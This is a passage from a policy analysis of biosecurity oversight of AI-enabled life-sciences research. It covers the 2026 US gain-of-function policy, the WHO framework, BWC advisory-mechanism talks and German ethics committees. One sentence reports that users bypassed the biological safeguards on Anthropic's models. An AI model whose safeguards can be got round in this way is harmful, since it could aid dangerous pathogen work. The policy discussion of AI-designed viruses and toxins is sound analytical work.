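The new body, which OSTP calls an independent third party, is more independent of the applicant than of the government, because federal funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. The experts must cover about a dozen fields, including microbiology, ethics, cybersecurity and law enforcement. AI is not a required field, but the body can add others.

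The body may also audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. This addresses a weakness of DURC review, which relied heavily on researchers to report their own work. However, there is no minimum, so the body could audit almost none and still comply.

A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. One person's violation may count against the whole institution, as it does under the November screening policy. A researcher whose project unexpectedly becomes DGOF research must stop and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours, and can face the same penalties for failing to recognise the change. Because the penalties are heavy and the test is imprecise, a cautious university has good reason to discourage borderline projects that the policy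 was not intended to stop.

### Three sentences on computational work

OSTP covered computational research in one short paragraph. The first sentence applies the policy to proposals that include creating or modifying a biological agent as a result of in silico research, if the laboratory work would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research. This adds little, since nothing else in the policy exempts an experiment because its design came from a computer, but it does establish that mandatory review begins when someone proposes to make the designed agent.

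The design may not exist when the project is first reviewed. A group that plans to generate thousands of candidate genomes and build the best few cannot show them to a reviewer, who would have to judge the project from the kind of virus involved and the group's goals. Because researchers must keep evaluating their work after the grant begins, they would need to check again once they had chosen the designs.

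Almost all the outcomes also involve changing an existing agent. A committee can compare an altered influenza virus with its parent, but it has no parent to compare with a virus that has no close natural relative. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity's 2007 list included the creation of novel pathogens, but the 2026 list does not. If a group used RFdiffusion to design a toxin unlike any in nature and then made it, a lawyer could argue that the group had not enhanced a biological agent. An official could reply that OSTP clearly meant to cover creating agents as well as modifying them, but the policy's sentence about creation applies only to work that already meets the definition. The footnote on mirror organisms suggests that OSTP saw this problem for one kind of new organism and fixed it only there.

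OSTP wrote that purely computational research, including developing models and using them to design new biological agents, is "not prohibited" unless an entity of concern takes part. That phrase exempts the work only from the ban. Potential DGOF research isn't prohibited either, and it still needs review. OSTP could have put computational work outside the policy's scope, as the 2014 policy effectively did.

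CITI Program, which provides compliance training for research institutions, reads the passage narrowly, with the requirements applying when someone plans to create or modify an agent covered by the policy, or when an entity of concern is involved. OSTP probably intended this reading, because both DGOF categories refer to research "with a biological agent", and a group working only on a computer has no agent.

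OSTP promises to convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. The group has nothing to approve and no stated power to intervene, although Nextgov described it as a new oversight body that would review the use of the technology. OSTP set no deadline for the group's first meeting and did not require it to report. In 2025, the National Academies recommended that officials agree beforehand on which scientific developments should prompt an evaluation. The group could adopt that method, though nobody has told it to. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and consider new technology when it does, so its next scheduled chance to add computational work could come as late as 2030.

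The policy has no specific rule for general-purpose models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), developers have written some frameworks themselves. OpenAI published one in May 2026 covering biological and other risks. In June Anthropic proposed that governments require the most advanced developers to test for catastrophic risks and answer to a public agency. Three months later Anthropic reported that some users, whom it described as working scientists, had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models, though it did not claim that they intended harm. The DGOF policy would apply to such scientists only if they had federal funding, and then only to their own research.

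### Is bioinformatics covered?

The definition of life-sciences research makes the narrow reading less certain, because it covers every discipline and method of biology and lists bioinformatics, genomics and proteomics by name. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, a compliance page for its staff, repeats this wording.

Several duties depend on this definition alone. A university with federal life-sciences funding must evaluate all its life-sciences research against the DGOF categories and train its researchers every year. Everyone who applies for that funding must sign an attestation. Read literally, these rules require a federally funded group that writes software for predicting protein structures to attest that its work is not DGOF research.

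Agencies could resolve this in their guidance by exempting computational work, as NIH did under the 2014 policy.

They might prefer to keep the attestation because it would make computational biologists consider misuse at least once, which the earlier policies did not. Applicants must consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones. But they attest only to whether the project itself is DGOF research, and for researchers who do no laboratory work the answer will nearly always be no. The attestation does not cover whether the finished model could help another group do DGOF research, which is the concern biosecurity organisations had raised about biological AI models.

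CITI Program noticed a related inconsistency in which institutions need a review committee. One section requires an IRE at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential to be DGOF, while another requires one at every institution that receives federal life-sciences funding. Under the second rule, a college whose only such grant pays for genome-analysis software would need at least five people qualified to review pathogen experiments.

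The policy forbids computational research outright only on the basis of who takes part. Federal agencies may not fund life-sciences research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. A joint project with a laboratory in such a country to model wheat proteins would therefore be ineligible, while an entirely American project to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity would be eligible and, on the narrow reading, would need no review. The rule seems designed to keep American money and knowledge from rivals, and it does not depend on how dangerous a model might be.

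### The AI-designed bacterial viruses

The August 2026 *Science* study in which AI designed 16 working bacteriophages shows what these rules would mean in practice. The researchers generated the genomes with a model, then made the viruses in a laboratory. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages and are dangerous only to the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The model's training data excluded viruses that infect plants or animals. These precautions were largely voluntary. The team had already posted the results as a preprint in September 2025, and the model is open source, so other scientists have already adapted it for other tasks.

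Suppose a federally funded American university group had done the whole project under each of the three policies.

| Step | 2014 policy | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model | Exempt, as computational work | Voluntary review, if the model could lead to the design of a novel agent | Not prohibited; the researcher probably has to attest |
| Design the genomes | Exempt | Voluntary review | Not prohibited |
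| Make and test the viruses | No review, because no bacteriophage is a listed agent | No required review, because they are not listed and pose no pandemic threat | The researcher attests; no further review unless serious societal consequences are possible |
| Release the model | No review | Voluntary, as part of a risk mitigation plan | No review |

No step would have needed a committee's approval under any of the policies. Under the 2014 and 2024 policies, the researchers could have checked a list, but under the 2026 policy they would have to work through the definitions. The viruses count as biological agents because they kill a living organism. If the group wanted them to attack more strains of bacteria, which would help treat antibiotic-resistant infections, it would also be seeking a change in host range, one of the seven outcomes. The project falls outside review only because a virus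 that kills *E. coli* is very unlikely to cause significant harm to society. Someone would have to make and sign that judgement, and the review body could audit it later.

The result would be different for a virus that infects people. Under the 2014 policy, even the laboratory stage would have escaped review if the virus was not on the list. The 2024 policy would have required review of that stage if the researchers expected to make a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The 2026 policy would prohibit federal funding for it or send it to the review body. Doni Bloomfield, a lawyer who worked on the 2026 data proposal, told Pappas that scientists should not extend the method to viruses of more complex organisms without safeguards.

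If one grant pays for both the design and the laboratory work, the 2026 review happens before either starts. But if the group applies only for money to train the model and design genomes, on the narrow reading nobody has to review the project. The group could then publish the designs, and a laboratory with private funds or in another country could make the viruses. Splitting a project this way would be easy, and computational and laboratory groups often work separately for ordinary reasons.

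Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Pappas that the challenge is to connect existing rules to the new ability to design biology digitally. Allison Berke of RAND, a research organisation, said such rules are hard to write because nobody knows whether a model would need influenza data to recreate the 1918 pandemic virus or could work it out from a general collection of viral genomes. She also did not know whether full ability to design viruses would follow the first signs of it in six months, in a year or much later. The interagency group would need answers to both questions to know when to act. Berke thought American lawmakers were waiting for a "shocking demonstration" of what AI can do in biology.

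### Mixed reactions

Most of the public argument has been about virology, and even scientists who want tighter controls disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's oversight, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and found it clearer than its predecessor, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He was less sure about the 2026 policy, and the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), which excerpts a report in *Science*, quotes him as saying that its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His complaint about vague wording is worth taking seriously because he supports stricter control. It contradicts ASPR's web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which presents the policy as a single clear standard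 in place of several subjective ones.

Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of research connected with infectious diseases. That motive is difficult to prove, and ASPR denies any intention to impede basic or applied research. But the penalties could impede research whatever the government intended.

ASM (2026) supports strong oversight of pathogen research but argues that the policy defines its prohibited categories so broadly that the country would be less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), the consultant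 Brenna Doran asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members.

Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for the campaign group Biosafety Now, called the policy "excellent" in *Headwinds and harm*, a reply to an article by W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff. They had argued that the United States needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson wants scientists to keep studying dangerous natural viruses. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that it does not spread easily between people. But he opposes making viruses more dangerous, and challenged his opponents to name a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from doing so.

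This is a fair challenge, but the line is harder to draw in actual grant applications. A group that grows drug-resistant variants of a virus to test whether a new medicine will keep working makes the virus more dangerous in one respect, but doctors may need the result. The policy leaves such cases to the review body.

University associations have mostly explained the policy to their members. COGR had complained that the 2024 policy "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. It had earlier objected to assessing an unlimited range of agents, which is close to what universities must now do. COGR issued a summary of the new rules in August 2026, according to ABSA's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains the duties and deadlines to members of FASEB,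 a federation of biology societies, without taking a position. Few critics or supporters seem to have discussed the computational passage.

### Deadlines from October 2026 to January 2027

Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance. Officials also had until 17 November to prepare the list of entities of concern. As of early December, agencies do not appear to have announced either the body or the guidance. Neither the Congressional Research Service's overview, updated on 16 November, nor the law firm Jones Day's (2026) description of the policy a day later mentions either one. Agencies may have appointed members without announcing it, but universities can't follow the guidance until it is published.

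The agencies can argue that they still have time to issue guidance. The policy's opening section allows them 180 days, until 16 January 2027, but its implementation section allows 120. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, uses the 120-day deadline.

The delay mainly hurts laboratories. NIH is keeping projects flagged under the 2025 order on hold until it sets its own requirements, and the suspension ends only when both the guidance and the review body are in place. Some virologists may therefore have been waiting since mid-2025 for a decision that might be in their favour. Computational groups can continue working, but they still don't know whether they must attest.

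Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees, name an official contact, start annual training and write procedures for identifying DGOF research. If agencies take the longer deadline for their guidance, universities could not learn what the committees are supposed to do until that date.

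## International bodies that have added AI to dual-use guidance

US research policy applies mostly to American institutions and US-funded research. A group elsewhere that wanted to train a model on viral genomes would answer to its own government, and many governments have no system for overseeing dual-use research. The obvious starting points for common rules are the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance of 2022, which any country can use, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which legally binds its member states. WHO's guidance mentions AI only briefly. The convention's members have spent four years negotiating a scientific advisory body that could study AI, and by August 2026 they had agreed on most of its design but had not set it up.

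### The WHO framework

WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is mainly for officials who write national policy and regulations. It is also for scientists, universities, funders, publishers, companies and civil society groups. WHO pointed out that risks can arise in do-it-yourself laboratories. WHO could address a much wider audience than the DURC policies do because it was not trying to make its guidance compulsory.

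The framework uses the term "biorisk management" for three activities that governments often handle separately: preventing laboratory accidents, protecting dangerous materials and information from theft or unauthorised access, and overseeing dual-use research. WHO wants governments to involve several ministries, including health, and to use methods such as horizon scanning to spot new technologies early. It also wants risks considered at every stage of a project, from the first idea to the application of the results, so funders would consider misuse when reviewing grant applications and publishers would do so when reviewing papers.

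WHO left the form of these checks open. It provided separate checklists for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and the private sector, to help each group see which parts of a governance system it has and which it lacks. It said the framework was not meant to be "prescriptive" or to set specific standards, because countries differ in their resources and priorities. A government could respond with a law, a code of conduct or a training course, and WHO would have no means of objecting if it did nothing.

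### What the framework covers in AI

WHO's 2010 guidance concentrated on infectious agents and toxins. In 2022 WHO extended the scope to all life sciences and to fields "converging" with them, including AI and machine learning. It warned that risks can emerge where the fields meet and that existing rules may not cover them. Its examples included the misuse of drug-discovery AI to identify toxic molecules, a risk that Sean Ekins's company had demonstrated with its own model.

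WHO's framework clearly covers in silico biology. WHO counts bioinformatics as a life science and names it among the fields with dual-use potential, and the introduction has no equivalent of NIH's exemption for computational experiments. WHO includes biological AI models as a product of convergence, but did not define them or say which ones should cause concern.

General-purpose models are further from the scope of the WHO guidance. WHO defines DURC as research for peaceful purposes that people could easily misapply to do harm "with no, or only minor, modification", a phrase that OSTP also used in the 2024 US policy. The definition does not mention biology, but according to the glossary, the term has generally referred to the life sciences. WHO says that its principles for dual-use research more broadly also apply to other scientific fields. A government that wanted to review work on language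 models could cite that statement in support but would have to write the rules itself.

The WHO framework would give a health ministry good reasons to have a university review a protein design model such as RFdiffusion before publishing it, since the model belongs to a converging field and someone could misuse its output. But the framework does not provide a threshold, a list of worrying capabilities or a test to run on the finished model. WHO included seven worked scenarios to help with hard cases, and none is devoted to AI. The closest may be the one on mutational scanning, a laboratory method that measures the effects of many mutations. These experiments produce the functional data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict.

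This is partly because WHO issued the framework in September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before most of the proposals for reviewing biological AI models. Madad and Lentzos (2024), in *Building Trust Through Transparency in Biorisk Management*, called its publication a significant milestone in global health security. Lentzos is not a neutral judge, since she was the rapporteur of the WHO working group that drafted the framework's values and principles. But few other international documents offer a starting point for a country with no system.

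### WHO's work since 2022

WHO described the framework as a living document that it would keep re-evaluating. In 2023 it sought members for a Technical Advisory Group on dual-use research. The call for experts, circulated by the InterAcademy Partnership of science academies, listed AI among the relevant fields. The group gives WHO independent advice on biological risks and related technologies. WHO's web page *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* includes reports of the group's meetings in April, June and October 2024 and January 2025. WHO does not appear to have issued separate guidance on reviewing AI models or added any to the framework.

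AI has come up in WHO's work with journals. On 30 September 2025, shortly before *Science* published the paper on AI-redesigned proteins, WHO met representatives of major scientific publishers, journal editors and a preprint publisher. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, they reviewed the existing practices of asking authors to declare possible misuse, sending papers to expert reviewers, and passing difficult cases up for a decision. The difficulties they identified included AI, conflicting definitions of dual-use research, and researchers' lack of awareness.

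A preprint publisher's presence mattered because computational biologists often post their work online before any journal has reviewed it. But an author declaration works only if the author recognises the danger, and many model developers have no training in biosecurity. To improve awareness, WHO now offers an online course on dual-use research in several languages, which covers the misuse of emerging technologies as well as of biological research, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. Such a course might have helped Ekins before his conference talk.

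WHO has also turned the framework into software. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) describes this software, the Biorisk Implementation and Evaluation Tool, which has separate versions for governments and institutions. Users work through a series of steps and receive a risk score and a list of priorities. Ministries could learn from the tool that they have no oversight of dual-use research. But because it assesses systems of governance, a university could not use it to decide whether to publish a particular model.

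### What the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits

The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. Under its central article, states may not make or keep biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. The ban therefore covers such a virus even if AI designed it.

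A state that used RFdiffusion to develop a toxin for a weapon would therefore break the convention, but a university that published RFdiffusion to help people design medicines would not, even if a stranger later used it to design a poison. The same would be true of a general-purpose language model. The convention also requires members to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within their territory, but it does not require them to review research, and states have chosen very different ways to meet the duty.

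The ban is also hard to enforce. The convention has no formal verification system, so no inspectors check whether states comply. In the 1990s, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. A small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, handles administration with three permanent staff and a fourth whose post lasts until 2027. Verification would be difficult for AI in any case, because a weapons programme and a vaccine laboratory might run the same software.

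In 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it. The group covers seven topics, including scientific developments, verification and national laws, and decides everything by consensus, so a single state can block its report. The members also asked the group to design a mechanism for reviewing new science. According to the International Science Council (2025), the convention had until then relied on ad hoc expert panels and occasional submissions from national delegations.

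### An advisory mechanism that could study AI

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, set out how a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism would work. States could use the mechanism to get advice on biological AI models.

1. A Review Conference, which normally meets every five years, chooses a broad theme by consensus.
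2. The annual Meeting of States Parties picks a specific topic within the theme, such as models that generate viral genomes.
3. A Review Group, to which every member state can send one expert, meets for four days and writes a general review.
4. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts meets twice, for three days each time, and writes findings and recommendations.
5. The next annual meeting receives both documents and decides what to do, if anything.

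The experts could therefore report by December on a topic chosen the previous December. They would have to adopt their reports by consensus, but could include minority views. Governments would nominate the experts, but they would serve as individuals.

The main committee would draw on people from universities, research institutes, biological companies and defence organisations. The draft did not mention AI developers, but it allowed temporary groups of up to 15 people, with outside specialists from industry, for subjects that need special expertise. Such a group would need sufficient money, and any state could stop it by objecting within a set period.

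The mechanism could advise on scientific developments that pose a significant risk, on how countries govern science, and on codes of conduct, so states could ask it how to review biological AI models. It would have no authority over policy, but it is probably the most direct way the convention's members might eventually agree on common advice about such reviews.

The draft's passages on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" but do not name AI. At a UNIDIR event in January 2026, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson recommended that states make the convergence of AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first theme. She argued that "AI model updates happen in weeks, while our diplomatic cycles take years", according to UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026). She warned that if states set up the mechanism without a theme, they could lose another year choosing one.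 Her proposal would save time at the start, but a yearly report would still lag behind the models. The experts would probably be more useful on questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which capabilities should cause concern.

Scientists had already tested the idea on AI in February 2024, when they met in Trieste to simulate a meeting of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention. The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024) describes how experts from all five UN regional groups discussed the benefits and risks of AI for biosecurity and international cooperation. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's summary, 38 experts from 32 countries took part, and they stressed the need to monitor trends in AI continuously. The exercise showed that scientists from many countries could discuss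 the subject productively, but it was a weaker test of the politics because the participants did not have to negotiate on behalf of their governments.

### The chemical weapons comparison

The treaty on chemical weapons has a scientific advisory body, which the biological convention lacks. This body is the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 25 members serve in a personal capacity. In March 2026, a temporary group under the board completed its report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At a UNIDIR meeting in August 2026, participants drew on the experience of the board and several other bodies to discuss what a similar mechanism for the biological convention could look like.

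The group concluded that AI offers clear opportunities, that experts should keep control of it, and that it should support rather than replace their judgement. The OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slide presentation of the findings, adds that the group assessed AI only from a scientific and technical perspective and left political questions to the organisation's head and member states. Its advice included training and partnerships between countries that lead in AI and developing countries. The group's work is not binding and does not amount to a review of research projects. But with a standing board in place, the chemical weapons body could complete a study of AI while the biological convention's members were still debating how to appoint experts.

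The study may also have some bearing on biology. The chemical treaty covers toxins, whatever their origin, so an AI-designed toxin falls under both the chemical and biological weapons conventions. A new virus falls only under the biological one, so the chemical weapons body can't substitute for a biological weapons body on the agents that worry biosecurity organisations most.

### Negotiations up to August 2026

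The working group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. Its seventh session closed that December without a final report, according to Richard Guthrie's CBW Events report *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). An extra session in February 2026 made modest progress, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

The ninth session met in Geneva from 17 to 21 August 2026. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened it by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, possibly referring to the bacteriophage study that *Science* published that month. He told delegates that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges" as well as opportunities for medicine, and that these abilities might outpace governments' capacity to prevent their misuse.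 He made these remarks, which Guthrie reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), to argue for finishing the negotiations, and he did not propose any rule on AI.

Delegates settled much of the remaining text on the advisory mechanism that week. They agreed that the Review Group would report to states every year and that the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. They also agreed on how to choose the Reporting Committee and fill vacancies on it. They had not settled how far the mechanism would depend on consensus, what powers the annual meeting would have over it, or some of the wording on appointing its leaders. Only the United States did not join the consensus on one passage about the geographical and gender balance of experts.

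By the end of the session, states had agreed on 93.5% of the whole draft report, either formally or in informal talks. This agreement is provisional, because no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted unless delegates later agree to the complete document.

The hardest disputes have little to do with AI. For decades some importing countries have wanted to challenge refusals of export licences for biological equipment, while exporting countries have insisted on deciding for themselves. States also disagree about verification and about who may pay into a fund for scientific cooperation. Many delegations treat the cooperation scheme and the advisory mechanism as a pair, so an argument about export licences could prevent a committee from studying viral genome models. Guthrie reported that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations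 broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also objected to several passages of the draft.

The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. If delegates adopt the report, a Review Conference in 2027 could set up the mechanism. Meyer wanted that conference to put parts of the report into effect immediately, because states might otherwise have to wait for the next one in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic but warned that the process "risks imploding" without agreement. Some delegates had privately begun to ask whether another forum would be better, and Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol was an obvious choice. The Protocol bans using biological weapons but not developing them, so its members would have even less reason to discuss how a university reviews an AI model.

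### AI as a tool for checking compliance

Some of the diplomatic interest in AI is instead about using it to enforce the ban. In 2025 the United States encouraged countries at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to join an American-led initiative on AI and verification, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Researchers in Hamburg are developing an AI system to detect whether someone has replaced the bacteria in an industrial process with a strain that produces something harmful. The system is meant to protect companies' confidential details, which could make inspections less intrusive.

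Such projects do not oversee AI research. RAND's Risk Index Observatory, which RAND staff presented at a UNIDIR event during the August session, might help with that. It rates AI-enabled biological tools, including protein design programs, on a graded risk scale and aims to identify the most worrying ones early without broad restrictions on research. A committee applying the WHO framework to RFdiffusion could use a rating like this to supply the threshold that WHO left out, but no government has to accept RAND's ratings.

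### Use in national rules

| Text | Binding on states? | AI research it covers | National use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO framework, 2022 | No | In silico biology; AI where it meets the life sciences; other fields only if a state chooses | Uganda has piloted it |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | No research review; a ban on developing weapons with any kind of model | States must prohibit biological weapons at home |
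| Working group's draft report | No; states have not adopted it | "Emerging and converging technologies", with no type of model specified | None yet |
| OPCW report on AI, 2026 | No | AI as it affects the ban on chemical weapons | None apparent |

Uganda seems to have gone furthest in using the WHO framework. WHO Africa's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* introduces the pilot by describing the convergence of the life sciences, biotechnology and AI as an opportunity that also carries a risk of misuse. The pilot led to a report on managing biological risks and dual-use research in Uganda. A pilot can show officials which laws and institutions they need, but Uganda does not appear to legally require review of AI models.

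India has proposed something closer to DURC. At a conference in New Delhi in December 2025, its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, promoted a National Implementation Framework for the Biological Weapons Convention that would cover identification of high-risk agents, oversight of dual-use research, domestic reporting, incident management and training. The account of the framework in Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'* does not mention AI. A system that starts from a list of agents could easily miss an AI model, as the 2014 US policy did.

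The working group's draft would encourage all members to strengthen national oversight of dual-use materials, technologies and science. Under another paragraph, states should consider their own circumstances when they develop measures against the misuse of biology arising from new technologies. Members have disagreed even over voluntary codes. The October 2025 draft welcomed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a model code of conduct for scientists. In August 2026, however, the United States wanted to delete the reference, Iran wanted only to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

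No state appears to have turned the AI passages of any of these texts into national rules. Germany and China have brought some AI research under ethics review, but through their own systems. Germany's committees for ethics in security-relevant research predate the WHO framework and appear in it.

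## Germany and China: research ethics review that covers AI

German and Chinese committees can already review AI research, even when it has nothing to do with biology. In Germany, committees at universities and institutes advise on research in any discipline that others could misuse. China has required ethics review of some research since December 2023, and certain AI projects also need approval from a panel of outside experts. The German system is much closer to DURC review in purpose, but the Chinese system has far more power to stop a project.

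### Germany's definition of misuse

Germany's system grew out of the same bird flu controversy as the US one. In 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's largest public research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, responded with recommendations for every field of research, which they updated in 2022.

*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) defines "security-relevant research" as research that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that people could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Such research is "of concern" if the misuse can occur directly and the potential damage is significant.

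The DFG and the Leopoldina therefore kept the two main qualifiers in the US definition but dropped the restriction to life sciences, and they have no list of agents. Adding dignity and freedom also matters for AI, because software that recognises people by the way they move may endanger nobody's health, but a government could use it for surveillance and repression. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert give this example, along with speech recognition for monitoring conversations and research that makes disinformation campaigns more efficient.

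Lengauer (2022), in *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*, lists ten recommendations. Researchers should analyse, reduce and document the risks of their work, and consider what risks publication might add. Institutions should train their staff, write ethics rules and set up advisory committees (KEF in German). The DFG and the Leopoldina accept that researchers may occasionally have to abandon a project.

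The two organisations created the Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research, co-chaired by Thomas Lengauer, to put the recommendations into practice. It has about 12 members, and in 2024 one of them was a professor of machine-learning theory, expertise that the US policies do not require. The Joint Committee supports the KEFs and surveys their work but leaves decisions on individual projects to the institutions. The Leopoldina reports that the committee's mandate now runs until 2030.

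### How a German committee reviews a project

Under the Joint Committee's model statutes, which institutions can adapt, a German university group planning to develop the movement-recognition software should consult its KEF before starting if the project carries significant security-relevant risks. The researchers have to recognise the risks themselves, as under DURC. The Joint Committee published guiding questions in 2020 that can help, and at least 30 institutions use some kind of checklist or questions. The ethics committee of the informatics department at the University of Hamburg asks applicants about both general misuse and military use.

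The KEF would weigh the benefits of the software against its likely misuse and the possible damage. It would also consider the harm of not doing the research, which the US definition of DURC does not mention. It might recommend that the group publish fewer details or consult it again before publication. In 2022 and 2023, KEFs took between a week and three months to answer. Their opinions are advisory, and the researchers remain responsible for deciding whether to go ahead.

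The DFG asks applicants for funding to check for misuse and, if they find a direct risk, to explain the benefits and how they would reduce the danger. They must attach the KEF's opinion if their university's rules require one. The federal research ministry goes further in its calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology, requiring applicants to consult their KEF in advance if their institution has one. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert do not mention a similar condition for AI. The higher education laws of Brandenburg, Hesse, Lower Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein explicitly require universities to involve research ethics committees.

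None of these rules would require a company to consult a KEF about a language model it developed with its own money. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap for universities either, because it exempts research models.

### What the committees have reviewed

In September 2024, Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies advising more than 300 research institutions. Some institutions, including 15 Bavarian universities, share one, and about a third of the institutions rely on a single commissioner instead of a committee.

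The Joint Committee's four surveys recorded at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about one per KEF, and KEFs advised outright against nine of them. The true number of cases is higher because many institutions did not answer. In the latest survey, 72 of the 142 contact persons replied and reported 30 cases from 11 KEFs for 2022 and 2023. DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026) announces a newer Joint Committee report.

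| Subject of the 30 cases, 2022–2023 | Number |
|---|---|
| Biology | 7 |
| Engineering | 6 |
| Computer science | 2 |
| Not stated | 15 |

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert do not say whether either computer science case involved AI. Some of the 15 unidentified cases may have involved it, since contact persons often gave few details, probably for confidentiality. Even counting generously, KEFs had reviewed very little AI research by the end of 2023.

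The outcomes also show that KEFs spend much of their time on military cooperation and partners' military ties, rather than on misuse by strangers. They advised outright against two of the 30 projects. One was a clear case of arms cooperation, and the other involved Chinese partners known to work with the Chinese military. A KEF also partly discouraged the development of simulation software because the participating companies had close ties to the military. In biology, by contrast, the advice often resembled a DURC risk mitigation plan. One condition was that researchers resubmit risky results from experiments on potentially pandemic pathogens before publishing them.

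The Joint Committee is paying more attention to AI than these figures suggest. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert expect protein design programs and language models to get better at helping people develop unknown biological weapons, although they think the benefits for research still clearly outweigh the risks. Some Joint Committee members have run a simulated KEF consultation on the study in which Sean Ekins and his colleagues used a drug-discovery model to find toxic molecules. This is probably the most direct test so far of DURC-style review on an AI project, although the study was already public.

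### Criticism of self-regulation

Some of the strongest criticism comes from the Joint Committee itself. Contact persons rated the visibility of their KEF among colleagues below 50 out of 100 on average, and a quarter of them rated it below 30. This is a serious weakness because a voluntary system depends on researchers knowing whom to ask. Only 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching on the subject at their institution. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert add that many KEFs still do not work continuously and can lose the expertise they gain. *German academics are still too lax about work with military implications*, a Research Professional News report on an assessment by the DFG and the Leopoldina, describes a similar need for researchers to do more about security gaps.

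The DFG and the Leopoldina reply that laws can control research risks only to a limited extent, because methods change constantly and nobody can reliably predict how people will use the results. The argument fits AI well, since the US computing thresholds missed RFdiffusion. But it supports flexible criteria more than voluntary compliance. A law could require researchers to consult a KEF without dictating the KEF's decision.

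Legal scholars have concentrated on the related "civil clauses," by which some universities commit themselves to research for civilian purposes only. They have repeatedly pointed out that these clauses are hard to reconcile with the constitutional protection of academic freedom. To avoid this conflict, some universities have turned to KEFs, which can judge each project on its merits instead of applying a general ban. The protection of academic freedom may also make it difficult to give KEFs a veto.

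Politicians are now pushing for binding rules, but mainly to stop knowledge from reaching rival states. In 2026, after a controversy over cooperation with China at CISPA, a Helmholtz research centre, Christian Democrats in the governing coalition called for tying federal money to the protection of sensitive knowledge, and their Social Democratic partners called for an official list of sensitive technologies (dts Nachrichtenagentur, *Koalition will neue Regeln für Forschungs-Kooperationen mit China*, 2026). Holger Hanselka, president of the Fraunhofer Society, wants clear criteria and rejects blanket bans, according to *Forscher wollen Maßnahmen gegen Wissenschaftsspionage*.

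Under these proposals, a German group with no foreign partner may publish a dangerous model and satisfy every new security rule without ever consulting its KEF.

### China's two levels of review

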